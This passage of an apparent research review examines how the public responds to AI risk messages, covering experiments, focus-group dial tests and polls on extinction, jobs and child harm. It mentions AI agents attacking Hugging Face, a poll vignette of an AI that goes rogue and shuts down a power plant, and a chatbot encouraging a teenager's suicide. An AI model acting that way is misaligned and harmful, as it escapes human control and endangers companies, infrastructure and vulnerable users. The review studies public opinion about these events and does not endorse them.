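Their own data on Google searches are evidence against the explanation about death. Searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low by comparison. Raine's death was a reminder of mortality, but it also gave people someone to picture. Interest in AI regulation rose at the same time, though it had not risen noticeably after the 2023 statement on extinction. Search data are volatile,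 however, and many people may have been looking for news rather than preparing to act.

An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia tested more directly whether people become more concerned about AI risks when they can picture a victim. Participants read a short story about one of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim and half used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

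The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in the future, since the researchers based the others on news reports. People can therefore respond strongly to a danger that has not happened yet if the story has a character in it. But none of the stories was about human extinction, and a story about one victim might lead readers to picture something much smaller than extinction.

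Parents already seem to connect extinction with their own children. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported in September that some were asking whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. Trippenbach and colleagues treated children and existential risk as separate themes, so they could not test a message that combined the two.

They also discuss an apparent exception. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They explain that many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, warnings about losing control of AI should have become more persuasive once OpenAI's agents attacked a real company.

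### Catastrophic warnings on their own

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a researcher randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. One version focused on the danger, another on promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article. The experiment compared different tones for the same subject and did not compare messages about extinction with messages about jobs or bias.

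The frightening article raised perceived risk most. About 9% of its readers rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found it less believable than the other articles, which may have limited its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

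Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think that regulation would work, which seems to explain part of their support for it. That fits the survey by Bullock and colleagues, in which people rated governments' ability to enforce rules well above their trust in governments. However, the frightening article was the most effective at building support for a six-month pause in development, and readers who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. A campaigner who wants a new agency might therefore choose a different tone from one who wants a pause. These results need replicating because the researcher tested many outcomes without firm predictions.

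The Oxford experiment had a control group, so it is better evidence than the ranking on whether catastrophic warnings persuade people. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines had a similar effect on perceived danger. A warning about extinction can therefore be more persuasive than no warning, even if extinction ranks as the least compelling of six themes.

Some tests without a control group have produced more dramatic figures. In a pilot test by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read persuasive material may say it changed their minds because they think the researcher wants to hear that.

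The survey at the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asked attendees to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment both before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, which the researchers recorded as 50% and 70%. The median, which is the middle person's answer, can therefore jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

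Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the ten attendees who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist the argument, but experts may have been better able to judge the objections the moderator raised during the discussion.

The audience was also unusual from the start. The attendees' first figure was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and those who left early may have been less impressed.

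### Agreement without action

Campaigners usually want people to act, and changing their opinions doesn't guarantee that they will. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictional politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. The politician promised new jobs and higher productivity in the optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and mentioned both possibilities in the balanced one. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

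In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

People who read the pessimistic statement wanted more government action but were no more willing to sign a petition for it. This casts some doubt on the conclusion Trippenbach and colleagues drew from their ranking, that messages about jobs have the greatest power to mobilise people. Their own focus groups may explain why concern doesn't lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their positions.

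People are also poor judges of what they will do. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The survey's design may explain part of the gap, because the link to the petitions appeared only at the end. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt any ranking based on which messages people think would make them act.

Battiston and colleagues interviewed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. In the meantime, an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government had exposed participants to many other political messages, which evidently outweighed a single statement about AI. The researchers also asked about trust in governments, political parties, unions and technology tycoons, so someone could use their data to check whether gloomy messages about jobs lower trust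 in any of these.

### Present problems first, catastrophe later

Engagious, a message-testing firm, has come closest to testing a broad framing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences appeal to them and which put them off.

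The script that worked with all four groups began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then presented the attack on Hugging Face as an emerging problem. Next came the future risks that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or that AI might threaten humanity by itself. It ended with specific measures, such as government testing, incident reports and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis.

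The first-round script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Future risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

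The executives' failure with conservatives fits a suspicion that Vance and Sacks had both encouraged, that companies talk about danger for their own benefit. But changing the messenger does not always matter. In their experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues attributed the same message to a scientist or a journalist and found almost no difference. Neither speaker stood to gain from the message as the head of an AI company might.

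Besides changing the evidence between the two rounds, Engagious added an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood and dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves. Weeks of further news had also passed. The summary omits the number of participants and their dial scores, and focus groups are usually small, so they are better for finding ideas than for estimating how the public would react.

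It is also unclear how much the catastrophic part of the script added. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Present harms may have been enough to win that support, with the later warnings adding urgency at most. Engagious expected people to be more willing to believe in unfamiliar problems after hearing about familiar ones, but it describes no group that heard about catastrophe first or only about catastrophe.

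Brodeur and colleagues found some evidence that people connect AI's different dangers. Participants who were told that AI uses enormous amounts of energy rated its likely effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did on a scale from −100 to 100, a difference of about 5% of the range. Good news about AI and energy had no clear effect on this rating. Hearing about one present harm may therefore make people slightly more receptive to warnings about AI as a whole.

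The message about energy use also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points and lowered people's intention to use AI by 9.3 points, though it did not make them less interested in AI-controlled thermostats or fridges. A warning about an ordinary harm therefore put people off some AI products, which is the effect Andreessen and Thierer fear warnings about extinction will have on useful technology. Palm and colleagues' article on near-term harms had slightly reduced faith in science. Campaigners therefore can't assume that warning about everyday harms instead of extinction will do less damage to trust.

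Optimistic messages have not done especially well either. When Engagious tested a script about AI's benefits, participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements by public figures without naming them. 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation and 31% disagreed, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against overriding state AI laws.

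The order of the messages also affects how honest a campaign is with its supporters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will produce testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. Supporters who learned of that aim only later might feel used. The Engagious script avoids this problem because it describes the catastrophic risks before any request for support. Trippenbach and colleagues also concede that their strategy could stop at small measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

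### Whether the 2025 ranking still holds

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and no one appears to have repeated the test since. Later polls can help, but their questions differ. We need to separate whether people believe the danger is real, whether they want the government to deal with it, and whether they care about it more than about other things.

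In 2025, around 60% of people in several polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and the figures for autumn 2026 are similar. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a September survey of 1,000 voters in which 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI and 58% opposed building it. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reported a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Between 60% and 65% in each state, including more than half of Republicans, agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. One of the poll's sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for AI regulation.

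Americans now consider it about as important for the government to keep AI under human control as to protect jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in October's AP-NORC poll considered human control of AI extremely or very important for the government to maintain, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Toscano and Stone had found a similar balance before the summer's attacks. In their survey, 70% of voters wanted heavy penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.

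These results are consistent with the 2025 ranking, because a person can rate two things as very important and still prefer one when forced to choose. They also show that people support action against a loss of control when someone describes a specific event or government duty. Several of the 2025 messages may have been weaker simply because they included neither.

Some of the highest figures come from statements that are hard to disagree with. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group with links to advocates of regulation. In the survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should address it. Neither statement mentioned a drawback or an opposing argument. When the institute asked about government oversight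 in eight ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%, so the wording alone could change the result by 19 points.

People may also mean different things by "losing control" of AI. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores's campaign reported that New Yorkers had become much more willing to discuss AI risk by spring 2026, and that about 90% of those who stopped to talk had a full conversation about it. One reader replied that most people probably understood "loss of control" as companies, employers and governments using AI in ways ordinary citizens can't influence. If so, polls about control partly measure distrust of powerful institutions rather than fear of AI escaping human control.

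AI's low salience had changed least by early summer 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters named it as one of their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction without naming AI, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a political priority.

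Everyday worries also came to mind more easily that spring. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults describing aloud how they felt about AI. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation, although a few people said that even AI's builders did not seem to be in control.

Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face and September's warnings. The Engagious groups suggest that the attack made catastrophe believable to people who had dismissed it, so researchers can no longer safely assume that warnings about existential risk fail with the general public. Whether these warnings now score as well as messages about jobs and children is still unknown. Researchers could find out by retesting the original 18 messages alongside several new ones that mention the attack. If only the new existential-risk messages scored well, the improvement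 would be due to the incident, but if the original ones also scored higher than before, the public would have become more receptive to extinction warnings in general.
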